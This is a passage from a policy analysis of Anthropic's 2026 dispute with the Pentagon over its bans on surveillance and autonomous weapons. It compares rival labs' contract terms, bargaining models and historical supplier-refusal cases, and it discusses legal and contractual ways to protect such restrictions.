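xAI's agreement fits selection. By mid-February it had told the Pentagon that it would accept "all lawful use" at any classification level, a source told Axios. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the signed deal on February 23. Nothing in these reports suggests that xAI gave up a restriction to get it.

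But Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day. If officials had thought Grok could replace Claude, they would have had less reason to threaten to compel Anthropic. They probably considered xAI willing but Grok inadequate, which would make OpenAI's decision that week more important.

The bargaining model illustrates the difference. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the government, OpenAI's model 92 and Grok 80, switching suppliers costs 5, and a restriction reduces any model's value by 15. While OpenAI keeps the same restriction as Anthropic, its model is worth only 77, so Grok, without the restriction, is the best alternative. Anthropic's effective lead is then 100 − 80 + 5 = 25, which exceeds the 15 lost to the restriction, so the government should accept it. Once OpenAI drops the restriction, Anthropic's lead falls to 100 − 92 + 5 = 13, which is less than 15, so the government should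 leave.

OpenAI and Google had both loosened their restrictions before the dispute began. OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, as The Intercept noted. After its employees revolted over Project Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to give up all its restrictions until that fall.

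By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios. This probably had little to do with either of Anthropic's bans. One source said people would use those systems to make PowerPoint slides, not autonomous weapons.

These earlier changes could have been a slower race. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks in 2024, and its rivals could see that a lab with a reputation for caution was winning military work. But all the labs faced the same growing demand from the Pentagon, and they might have made these changes without watching one another. We can't tell from the order of events which explanation is right.

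The agreements after mid-February look more like a race. In mid-February, sources told Axios it was far from clear whether OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI accepted it on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Google followed with apparently weaker protections, and Nolan observed that Google could argue it was hardly the only company to have agreed.

Fear of punishment probably also played a part. Nolan noted that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing, and Anthropic's blacklisting had made those risks obvious. Even before the ultimatum, an official had acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to "set the tone" for talks with the other three labs. A lab that signs to avoid being blacklisted is responding to the government rather than to a competitor, but the published terms would look the same in either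 case. Google probably faced both pressures, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

Warren also cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the rivals' May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Anthropic, which had started with the strictest terms, was still defending its two bans in court in October, so any race to the bottom had not made it give them up.

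### Reactions that pushed the other way

OpenAI's behavior does not fit simple undercutting. The company says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also opposed the supply chain risk designation. In the game at the start of this section, a lab that drops its restriction alone gets a payoff of 6, but only 1 if its rival then accepts the same deal, so a lab that cared only about winning the contract would not have asked for its rivals to be offered the same terms.

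However, the request also carried little risk for OpenAI. Anthropic had just refused the "all lawful" standard, so it was unlikely to accept, and OpenAI was facing criticism for taking Anthropic's place. OpenAI's terms also did not become a common standard, judging by Google's. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. The answer would help show whether OpenAI won a concession or accepted what Anthropic had turned down.

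Customers and employees reacted quickly. Glover reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300% in the days after the announcement, but it is hard to tell how many users that was without knowing the usual number of uninstalls. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter, according to Townhall. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

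OpenAI announced its stronger surveillance language three days after signing. A race to the bottom doesn't easily explain this, because OpenAI already had the contract and had no competitive reason to ask the Pentagon for tighter terms. The backlash is the most likely cause, which suggests that public pressure can sometimes restore part of a restriction after a lab has given it up.

Anthropic received something like the reward in the game. In the April order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit judges cited evidence that the company had benefited financially from its refusal. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes". The judges also quoted an article in the trade publication Digiday, which suggested that giving up the $200 million contract might prove excellent marketing. But they accepted that Anthropic had also documented potentially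 significant losses. Anthropic refused before it could know how customers would respond, so the reward probably did not determine its decision.

Google faced much less public anger than OpenAI, even though its terms were apparently looser. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and the number had reached about a thousand by early May, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google went ahead anyway. The researcher, who said some colleagues did not know about the letter, suspected the company hoped people had accepted such deals as "the new normal". A former employee said layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize.

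This resembles the version of the game in which the public punishes a lab only if it gives up a restriction alone. xAI had signed before OpenAI, but few people expected restraint from xAI. OpenAI took most of the backlash because it had publicly supported Anthropic's position just before signing. By the time Google signed, refusing would have made it the exception. If that pattern holds, public pressure will be most effective at protecting a restriction before the first trusted lab gives it up.

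Google has kept some limits by choosing which projects to take on. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's part was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapons integration and target selection, according to Axios. A lab that declines a project does not need the Pentagon to honor a contract clause or anyone to monitor compliance. But xAI also entered the contest, so the Pentagon still had a frontier lab willing to do the work.

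## What do earlier disputes with restrictive suppliers show?

In earlier disputes, governments usually got the use a supplier had refused them, though some waited years or paid far more. Suppliers mostly kept their restrictions too, because the buyer found another way. The six disputes below are a rough check on whether a capability lead protects a supplier and whether a supplier's ban prevents the use it forbids.

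### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help Project Maven identify objects in drone footage. When the contract became public the next spring, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff there would be no follow-on contract. Six days later she wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that the company would not support AI for weapons but "honors its contracts". Google therefore kept working on Maven until March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement for Google.

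Google was leaving a project, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep its customer and limit two uses. The Pentagon made no known threat against Google. Refusing still meant giving up potential revenue. The Intercept (2019) reported from leaked papers that Google's executives had hoped the $9 million contract would grow to $250 million a year.

Google's lead rested more on its reputation than on what it had delivered. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, saw Google as the "global A team". Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that Cukor wanted Google's best research groups but got its cloud division, which was looking for customers. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven's early software, which came from several companies, was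 wrong more than half the time.

The Pentagon divided the work among several contractors. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists five awards between September 2018 and February 2020. Three went to ECS Federal, one to MORSE Corporation and one to a university team led by Carnegie Mellon. ECS Federal had been Google's partner and reseller on Maven, so the Pentagon could keep a familiar contractor while changing the underlying technology.

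Under the ECS Federal deals, Microsoft received about $30 million in subcontracts and Amazon about $20 million, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven, but others under the same deals do. Cukor also persuaded Palantir to build the software that soldiers would see. Palantir competed with other companies in a six-month pilot, after which its version became Maven Smart System.

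Even Google's own technology stayed in use for a while. Kraus reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after 2019, with another company maintaining them. This ended in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. According to The Intercept, a Google executive also told employees that an unnamed firm taking over part of Maven would run some of it on Google's basic cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

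The withdrawal probably slowed Maven down, and Kraus calls it a "major setback". One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul, arguing that better software would have prevented them. Nobody can test that claim, and early Maven software made many mistakes. But it is a serious form of the government's case, because a supplier's refusal might harm the people it is supposed to protect.

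The Pentagon's search for a replacement eventually made it dependent on Palantir. It certified Palantir as the only company able to supply Maven Smart System, reasoning that competing systems would need dozens or hundreds of additional data connections, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Palantir's existing connections gave it an access lead. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a formal program in its budget, a sign of longer-term commitment, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

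Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, after less than seven years, and accepted "any lawful purpose" terms in 2026. The project the pledge was aimed at had grown despite it. Nolan reported that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that belonged to the husband's employer, but it was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple refused to write software to bypass this protection.

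On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked iPhone. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the phone's erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the software delays between attempts. The judge acted under the All Writs Act, an old law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

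Apple argued that such software would create a back door to every similar phone. The government replied that the order covered one phone and that Apple could keep the software in its own hands. It attributed Apple's refusal to concern for "its business model and public brand marketing strategy". Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple.

The government's case depended on Apple having no substitute. *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016) said that neither the government nor Apple knew of any other way to get the data. As far as the FBI's leaders knew, that was true. But according to *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2018), the head of another FBI unit knew of a vendor that was almost 90% of the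 way to a solution. He had only begun contacting vendors in the days before the court filing, because he understood that his unit's classified tools were off limits in criminal cases.

The vendor demonstrated its method on March 20, 33 days after the order. The FBI opened the phone, and the judge withdrew the order on March 29, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. Vice's *Hacking Startup ‘Azimuth Security’ Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* later identified the vendor as a small Australian firm, and Gizmodo put its fee at about $900,000. The phone contained information about the husband's work and nothing about the plot.

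Apple kept its restriction, and the FBI got into the phone anyway. No higher court decided whether the order for Apple to help was lawful. In a separate New York case, another magistrate judge had refused to make Apple help, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The government appealed, then dropped that case too after someone gave investigators the passcode.

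In the coercion model, a large lead deters the government because the supplier might stop doing business with it. Apple couldn't escape a court order that way, so its apparent lead gave the government a reason to compel the company and very little reason to hold back.

Some officials also wanted access to more than this one phone. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reports that a senior FBI official said the bureau had seen it as "the poster child case" for winning access to encrypted devices. The head of the unit that had been trying to open the phone was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case. Punishing one lab to influence the others has the same motive, but here the law limited what the government could do. It had argued that Apple's help was necessary, so it could hardly continue once it had managed without Apple. The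 supply chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic contain no such limit, because a government can exclude a supplier more easily when it has an alternative.

### Starlink in Ukraine, and Starshield

SpaceX had a much stronger position. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, and no rival had a comparable network. That September, Ukraine asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to turn on coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched coverage off, then corrected this to say it had never been on. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

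The US government bought a different arrangement from SpaceX and made no known threat. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying for Starlink service in Ukraine, and news outlets later reported that it had obtained control over where some terminals would work. In September the Space Force gave SpaceX its first contract, worth up to $70 million, for Starshield, a separate service for governments. Musk wrote that Starlink had to be a civilian network and that the US government would own and control Starshield.

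SpaceX could keep a limit on its civilian product and sell its military product without it. In the bargaining model, the government bought out the restriction. This was possible because Musk objected largely to SpaceX taking part in combat, and handing control to the government resolved that objection. Anthropic had already tried something similar by building Claude Gov with looser terms than the commercial Claude. But Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance concerned the use itself, and giving the Pentagon more control would make that problem worse.

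The limits also did not end the attacks that Musk had worried about. Ukrainian sea drones struck the fleet at Sevastopol in October 2022, the month after his refusal, and Ukraine kept developing the drones. SpaceX's decision may have stopped one operation, but even a single refusal was serious for Ukraine, which had no say over a US company and no second supplier.

### The 2025 review of SpaceX's contracts

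Trump later tested SpaceX's position in a dispute unrelated to use restrictions. On June 5, 2025, while quarreling with Musk over a budget bill, Trump raised the possibility of canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He took this back within hours. Senator Warren warned in a letter that losing Dragon could threaten the government's ability to move astronauts and cargo to and from the space station. She noted that the Pentagon also depended heavily on SpaceX and had awarded it $7.6 billion since 2003.

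On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. Agencies had to list each contract's value and note whether viable alternatives existed, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). In the bargaining model's terms, the government was estimating SpaceX's effective lead before deciding what to do.

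The official purpose of the White House's review of SpaceX contracts was to find waste, but people familiar with the order told Reuters that it was meant to prepare for possible retaliation (KSL, *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*). About $22 billion in contracts was at stake. Officials concluded that they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Pentagon and NASA needed them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025).

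The SpaceX dispute is the clearest case of a supplier's lead protecting it from a hostile government. But the quarrel was already easing during the review, and Trump might have let it drop anyway. SpaceX was also not defending a restriction, so we can't infer from this case whether the government would have tolerated one from a supplier it disliked.

The protection was also stronger for existing work than for future work. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* reported that, during the review, Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in the planned "Golden Dome" missile defense system. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that other countries had started looking for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites because of Musk's unpredictability.

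Musk's threat to decommission SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft probably increased worries that suppliers would exploit the government's dependence on them. Such a threat reminds a customer how much it could lose by coercing its supplier, but it also confirms the customer's fear of being exploited. Amodei instead offered to help the Pentagon move away from Claude, which made Anthropic look more trustworthy but also easier to punish.

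### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's case is closer to the Anthropic dispute because it involved a ban on mass surveillance. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

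Microsoft had little lead to protect it, since Amazon and Google sell similar cloud storage. The *Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If they were right, the unit had left before Microsoft enforced its ban. Amazon did not confirm the move, and outsiders do not know what happened to the recordings. The surveillance probably continued, because the unit still had its data and at least one other place to keep it. No threat by Israel against Microsoft is publicly known, and Israel had little need to make one because the unit could leave so quickly.

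The case also shows how hard a usage policy is to enforce. Microsoft said it had not looked at the stored content, out of respect for customers' privacy, so it relied on its own business records and the journalists' reporting. Anthropic would have a similar difficulty seeing how a model on a classified network was used, and unlike Microsoft, it could not switch the service off.

Israel may have prepared for this kind of refusal years earlier. The *Guardian* reported in October 2025 that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the two companies from restricting how the government uses their services, even when a use breaks their standard terms. It also reported that Microsoft had competed for the contract, and that its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. A buyer with such a contract can do without a more restrictive supplier.

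### Drug makers and executions

Google, Apple, SpaceX and Microsoft each restricted a use on their own. With execution drugs, nearly a whole industry did.

Hospira was the only US maker of sodium thiopental, an anesthetic that most death penalty states used in lethal injections. It stopped making the drug in January 2011, after Italian authorities demanded assurances that nothing from its plant in Italy would reach executioners. States turned to pentobarbital, but that July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, told distributors not to sell it to prisons that carried out executions. In December the European Union began requiring export authorization for both drugs. More companies adopted similar bans, and when Pfizer tightened its own in May 2016, the *New York Times* reported that states had lost their last open-market source of federally approved execution drugs.

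States replaced the old supply in different ways. Texas and other states bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Florida and Oklahoma used midazolam, a sedative. Many states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, which protected sellers from public pressure. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

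The bans made executions slower and more expensive. South Carolina, which said it could not get the drugs, executed nobody from May 2011 until September 2024, the year after it passed a secrecy law. Arizona paid $1.5 million for one order of pentobarbital, according to documents the *Guardian* obtained in 2021. Nationally, executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, though courts and juries were also turning away from the death penalty. In 2025, executions rose to their highest level in more than a decade.

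Substitutes can also be worse for the people involved. In April 2014 Oklahoma used midazolam on Clayton Lockett, who died about 43 minutes after the execution began. The state's investigation mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line rather than the drug, but Oklahoma was using an unfamiliar method because it could no longer get the drug it had used before.

Drug makers relied on distributors to enforce their bans on use in executions, much as labs rely on integrators. In two disputes where the companies had clear terms, the outcome depended on the court. In 2017 the distributor McKesson complained that Arkansas had bought a paralytic drug from the company without disclosing that it was for executions. The state's supreme court let Arkansas use the drug anyway. The next year a Nevada judge halted an execution after the manufacturer Alvogen objected to the use of its midazolam.

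### How the cases compare with the predictions

| Case | Restriction | Supplier's lead | Substitutes | Threat | Fate of the restriction | Fate of the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No AI for weapons; no new Maven contract | Small | ECS Federal, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and others | None known | Dropped in 2025 | Continued and grew |
| Apple, 2016 | No software to unlock the phone | Seemed total, but lasted weeks | Azimuth | Court order | Kept | FBI unlocked the phone |
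| SpaceX, 2022–23 | No Starlink for some drone attacks | Very large | Few; SpaceX sold Starshield separately | None known | Kept for the civilian service | Attacks continued |
| SpaceX, 2025 | None in dispute | Very large | Few | Loss of contracts | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Small | Other clouds, reportedly Amazon's | None known | Kept | Probably continued |
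| Drug makers, since 2011 | No use in executions | Small singly, large together | Compounders, other drugs, nitrogen, firing squad | None prominent | Mostly kept | Delayed, then resumed at higher cost |

The bargaining model predicts that a buyer will leave a supplier with a weak lead if the restriction hurts the buyer more than the lead helps. The Google and Microsoft disputes both fit this prediction, and they suggest that switching has become faster. The Pentagon needed months to rebuild Maven around other companies, whereas Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data within days.

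These disputes give less support to the prediction that a strong lead protects the supplier. SpaceX's 2025 dispute fits it, but the government took Apple to court even though Apple's position seemed just as strong. The outcomes probably differed because of what each supplier could withhold. SpaceX could have disrupted space flights and launches that the government needed every month. Apple could withhold only its help with a phone, and the government thought a judge could order it to help. A lead seems to protect a supplier much more when the buyer needs its continuing cooperation than when one forced act would be enough. If so, a frontier lab has more protection for its next model than for the one it has already delivered.

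The execution-drug case fits the third prediction, that a restriction shared by many suppliers raises the buyer's costs without always stopping the use. It also shows that delay can be an achievement. South Carolina went thirteen years without an execution, much longer than any delay a single supplier achieved in the other cases. But the drug makers had advantages that AI labs lack. Executions brought them almost no revenue, so they lost little by refusing, and European governments backed their bans with export rules. The Pentagon is a far more attractive customer, and the US government opposes the labs' restrictions.

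The acceptance rule hardly applies to Apple or the drug makers, because they refused the one thing the government wanted from them. The FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone, and prisons wanted the drugs for executions. No lead over rival suppliers could have made those refusals acceptable. The Pentagon wanted Claude for many tasks that Anthropic's two bans did not cover, which left much more room for a deal.

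Public disputes probably make restrictions look less successful than they are, because a buyer that quietly accepts a supplier's terms makes no news. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans for more than a year before demanding their removal, and if the talks had gone differently, few people would have heard of the bans. Many other buyers may have quietly accepted restrictions, and many suppliers may have quietly dropped them. Six well-known disputes cannot show which is more common.

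The governments also had very different powers. The FBI could go to court, while Ukraine could only ask its supplier to cooperate. Israel's military could move its data but had no obvious way to punish a company in Washington State. None of these governments used anything like the supply chain risk designation, so these cases are weak evidence of how a supplier with a moderate lead would fare against a government willing to use such a measure.

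SpaceX is the most encouraging example for a leading lab, but its lead rested on rockets, satellites and launch sites that rivals need years to build, while a rival AI lab can catch up in months. Microsoft is the better comparison for how quickly a customer can switch suppliers, because its customer had reportedly left before the ban took effect.

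## What can protect a restriction when a lab's lead is small?

A lab with a small lead can keep both its restriction and the government's business only if the government can't escape the restriction by switching suppliers. A law that applies the restriction to every supplier would ensure that. Most other protections only help a lab withstand the consequences of refusing to drop a restriction, and the government can still buy an unrestricted model elsewhere.

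Suppose the leader's model is worth 100 to the government, the rival's is worth 97, and switching to the rival costs 5. The restriction reduces the value of any model it covers by 10.

| Who has the restriction | Leader's model, restricted | Best alternative, after switching | Most the government would pay the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 90 | 92 | no sale |
| Every supplier | 90 | 82 | 8 |
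| Every supplier for 8 of the 10, the leader for the rest | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Every supplier except one, whose model is worth 93 | 90 | 88 | 2 |

### A law that binds every supplier

If Congress bans a use, a lab's own ban on the same use places no extra burden on the government, so the burden of the restriction, *s*, falls to about zero. Even a lab with no lead can then keep its ban. If the law covers only part of what the lab bans, *s* falls by the burden of that part, as in the third row.

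The Pentagon sets most of the current rules on autonomous weapons itself. Its directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need. Under the 2024 defense authorization act, the department must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't need Congress's permission.

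Surveillance law offers firmer protection but has a large gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. Agencies can still buy similar records from data brokers without one. In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Toh and Ayoub note that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, and argue that agencies should need a warrant for much commercial data about Americans. In 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

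The 2026 proposals are in the annual defense bill. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The House had passed its own version by late July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with the Senate committee's. Lawmakers were still considering chip export controls for the bill in early December, according to the Washington Sun, so the AI rules were not yet law.

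Even if those rules pass, they may not cover everything the labs ban. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's steps but saw important gaps in protection for civilians. Enforcement is another weakness. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI systems from Congress. If nobody outside the department can see how it uses a model, the ban's strength depends on how the department's own lawyers interpret it.

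### The same terms for every lab

The Pentagon could get the same result without Congress by writing one restriction into every lab's contract, so that no lab would lose business for having it. But uniform terms can also be permissive. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum applies to all suppliers alike, and a lab that keeps a restriction cannot sell to the Pentagon at all, however good its model is.

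OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI, but equal treatment means the government gives up more when it makes a concession. In the earlier example, the government lost 40 by accepting the same restriction from four labs, which was more than the leader's advantage of 20. A lab could instead ask for a clause entitling it to any protection that a rival obtains. This would stop the government from singling it out, but the lab would have trouble enforcing the clause while its rivals' contracts are secret.

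### A clause that would have overridden the labs

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, nearly imposed loose terms on everyone. The government usually gets only the rights in the vendor's standard license when it buys commercial products through GSA's main contract program, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A lab's usage policy would therefore normally come with its product.

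GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released on March 6, would have reversed this. Vendors would have granted the government an irrevocable license "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of their makers' "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

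The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, and it let an agency and a vendor agree on different license terms for a particular order. A lab could therefore have asked an agency to restore its restriction, but any agency could have refused.

Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) pointed out that the no-refusal rule would affect filters and other guardrails that work while a model is running. The rule's effect on trained refusals was less clear, because it would bar the model from refusing on policy grounds but would not require the vendor to change the model.

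Industry objected to much of the draft, including its ban on foreign components. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) criticized the license itself, while conceding that "any lawful use" may sound reasonable. GSA published a new draft on June 17. It dropped both the broad license and the no-refusal rule, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explained in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The government would be able to use a model only for the purposes in the contract. It would also get only the commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That wording suits labs whose commercial models come with safeguards.

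GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that applies before formal rulemaking, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes and does not mention a return of the broad license. The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, and the government can suspend use of a model at any time, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). Vendors must also tell the government within seven days if a significant change weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently sees some guardrails as part of what it is paying for.

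The final clause also asks vendors to make reasonable efforts to train their models for accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that this leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". He still considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

GSA's retreat is the best evidence that suppliers can resist a government-wide term. It is a limited precedent, because many of the objections concerned data ownership and paperwork, and the Pentagon's agreements with the labs are not GSA contracts. Eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies 40% off usage-based prices with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Most civilian agencies have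 no use for autonomous weapons, so the expanded agreement is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon would accept Anthropic's bans.

### Agreements between labs

Companies can lawfully campaign together against a government rule, as GSA's critics did, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust law since 1961. Labs would run a much greater antitrust risk if they agreed not to sell without a restriction, though such an agreement would do more to worsen the government's alternatives.

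The closest precedent is a boycott of a government buyer. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, however worthy its purpose. Safety doesn't automatically excuse such agreements either; in 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

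A court might treat a pact on surveillance more leniently than price fixing and weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. But the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, belongs to the same administration that wants the restrictions removed. The Defense Production Act gives companies some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but here the government would have to sponsor an agreement directed against itself.

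Labs have made joint promises with official backing. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, signed commitments on severe AI risks at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The commitments did not restrict military use.

Each lab can also announce the same ban independently, which carries much less legal risk. In the version of the two-lab game where the public punishes only the first lab to give way, an announcement helps if it convinces a rival that the lab is more than 50% likely to hold firm. Announcements don't remove competition from a lab that never wanted the restriction. In the last row of the table, the most the government would pay the leader falls from 8 to 2 because one such lab has a model worth 93. If that lab's model were worth 96, the leader would lose the sale.

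### Building the limit into the product

A contractual ban works only if the buyer obeys it or the lab finds out about a breach, while a filter or a trained refusal works without either. These technical limits also make coercion less attractive, because a government that forces a lab to supply its model gets one that still refuses. In the coercion model, the government would incur *k* to get the same restricted model it could have had by agreeing to the lab's terms, so coercion would never be worthwhile unless the government could also remove the limit.

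OpenAI relies on this approach, but its safeguards work only while the company keeps running them. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to stop using some filters but not to retrain their models. In the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, however, the majority treated trained refusals as support for excluding Anthropic. A lab that moves its limits from filters into training could therefore protect them from a rule like GSA's but weaken its case in court against being excluded.

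Technical limits can also increase *s*. A filter that blocks surveillance of Americans will probably block some lawful foreign intelligence work too, which the buyer will see as a drawback. Making the filter more precise may require staff to examine what users are doing. The March draft would have restricted this through "eyes off" rules on government data, and the June draft kept strict limits on human access.

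A government can avoid a lab's controls by running an open-weight model. American open-weight models lag the frontier by about six months, so *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes too far, in their case, in arguing that open models have already matched it. Even so, a closed lab's safeguards cannot stop a government from using an older open model for a task that model handles well.

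### Not needing the government's money

Having other customers makes a lab less likely to give in, which lowers *q*. In the earlier example, where *q* was 50%, coercion brought a net gain of up to 3. If *q* is 20%, it brings no net gain at any lead.

Anthropic depended very little on its Pentagon contract. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026, according to Grogan. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at about $14 billion that month, so receiving the full $200 million within a year would have added only about 1.4%. By contrast, governments provided about 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024. An integrator that dependent on governments has much more reason than the lab to accept the Pentagon's terms.

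A lab is more exposed to government pressure than its direct contract suggests, though. Grogan notes that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies chips and cloud computing that Anthropic needs. According to Toh and Ayoub, Amazon shared a Pentagon cloud award worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which is also an Anthropic investor. Officials could pressure a lab through companies like these without touching its own contract. Nothing public suggests that Amazon or Google pressured Anthropic this way, but Hegseth's attempted ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic would have applied to both.

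### Do buyers abroad help?

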